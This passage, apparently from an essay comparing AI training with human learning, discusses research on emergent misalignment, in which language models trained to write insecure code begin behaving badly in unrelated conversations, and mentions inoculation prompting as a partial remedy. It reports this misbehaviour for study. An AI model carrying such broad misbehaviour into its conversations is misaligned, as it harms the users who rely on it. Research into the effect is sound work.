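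Recent experiments suggest that trained models can acquire something other than the training signal or a simple urge. In work on "emergent misalignment" from 2025 onwards, researchers trained language models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, which the training had not rewarded. Developers can partly remedy this with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that they want the bad behaviour in this case, so that it is less likely to spread to other cases. The essay on breeding notes that people's characters don't usually swing so widely in response to recent rewards, and suggests that the difference may lie in how gradient descent adjusts a network. If so, human learning may be a poor guide to this kind of failure, even though it resembles AI training more closely than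 evolution does.
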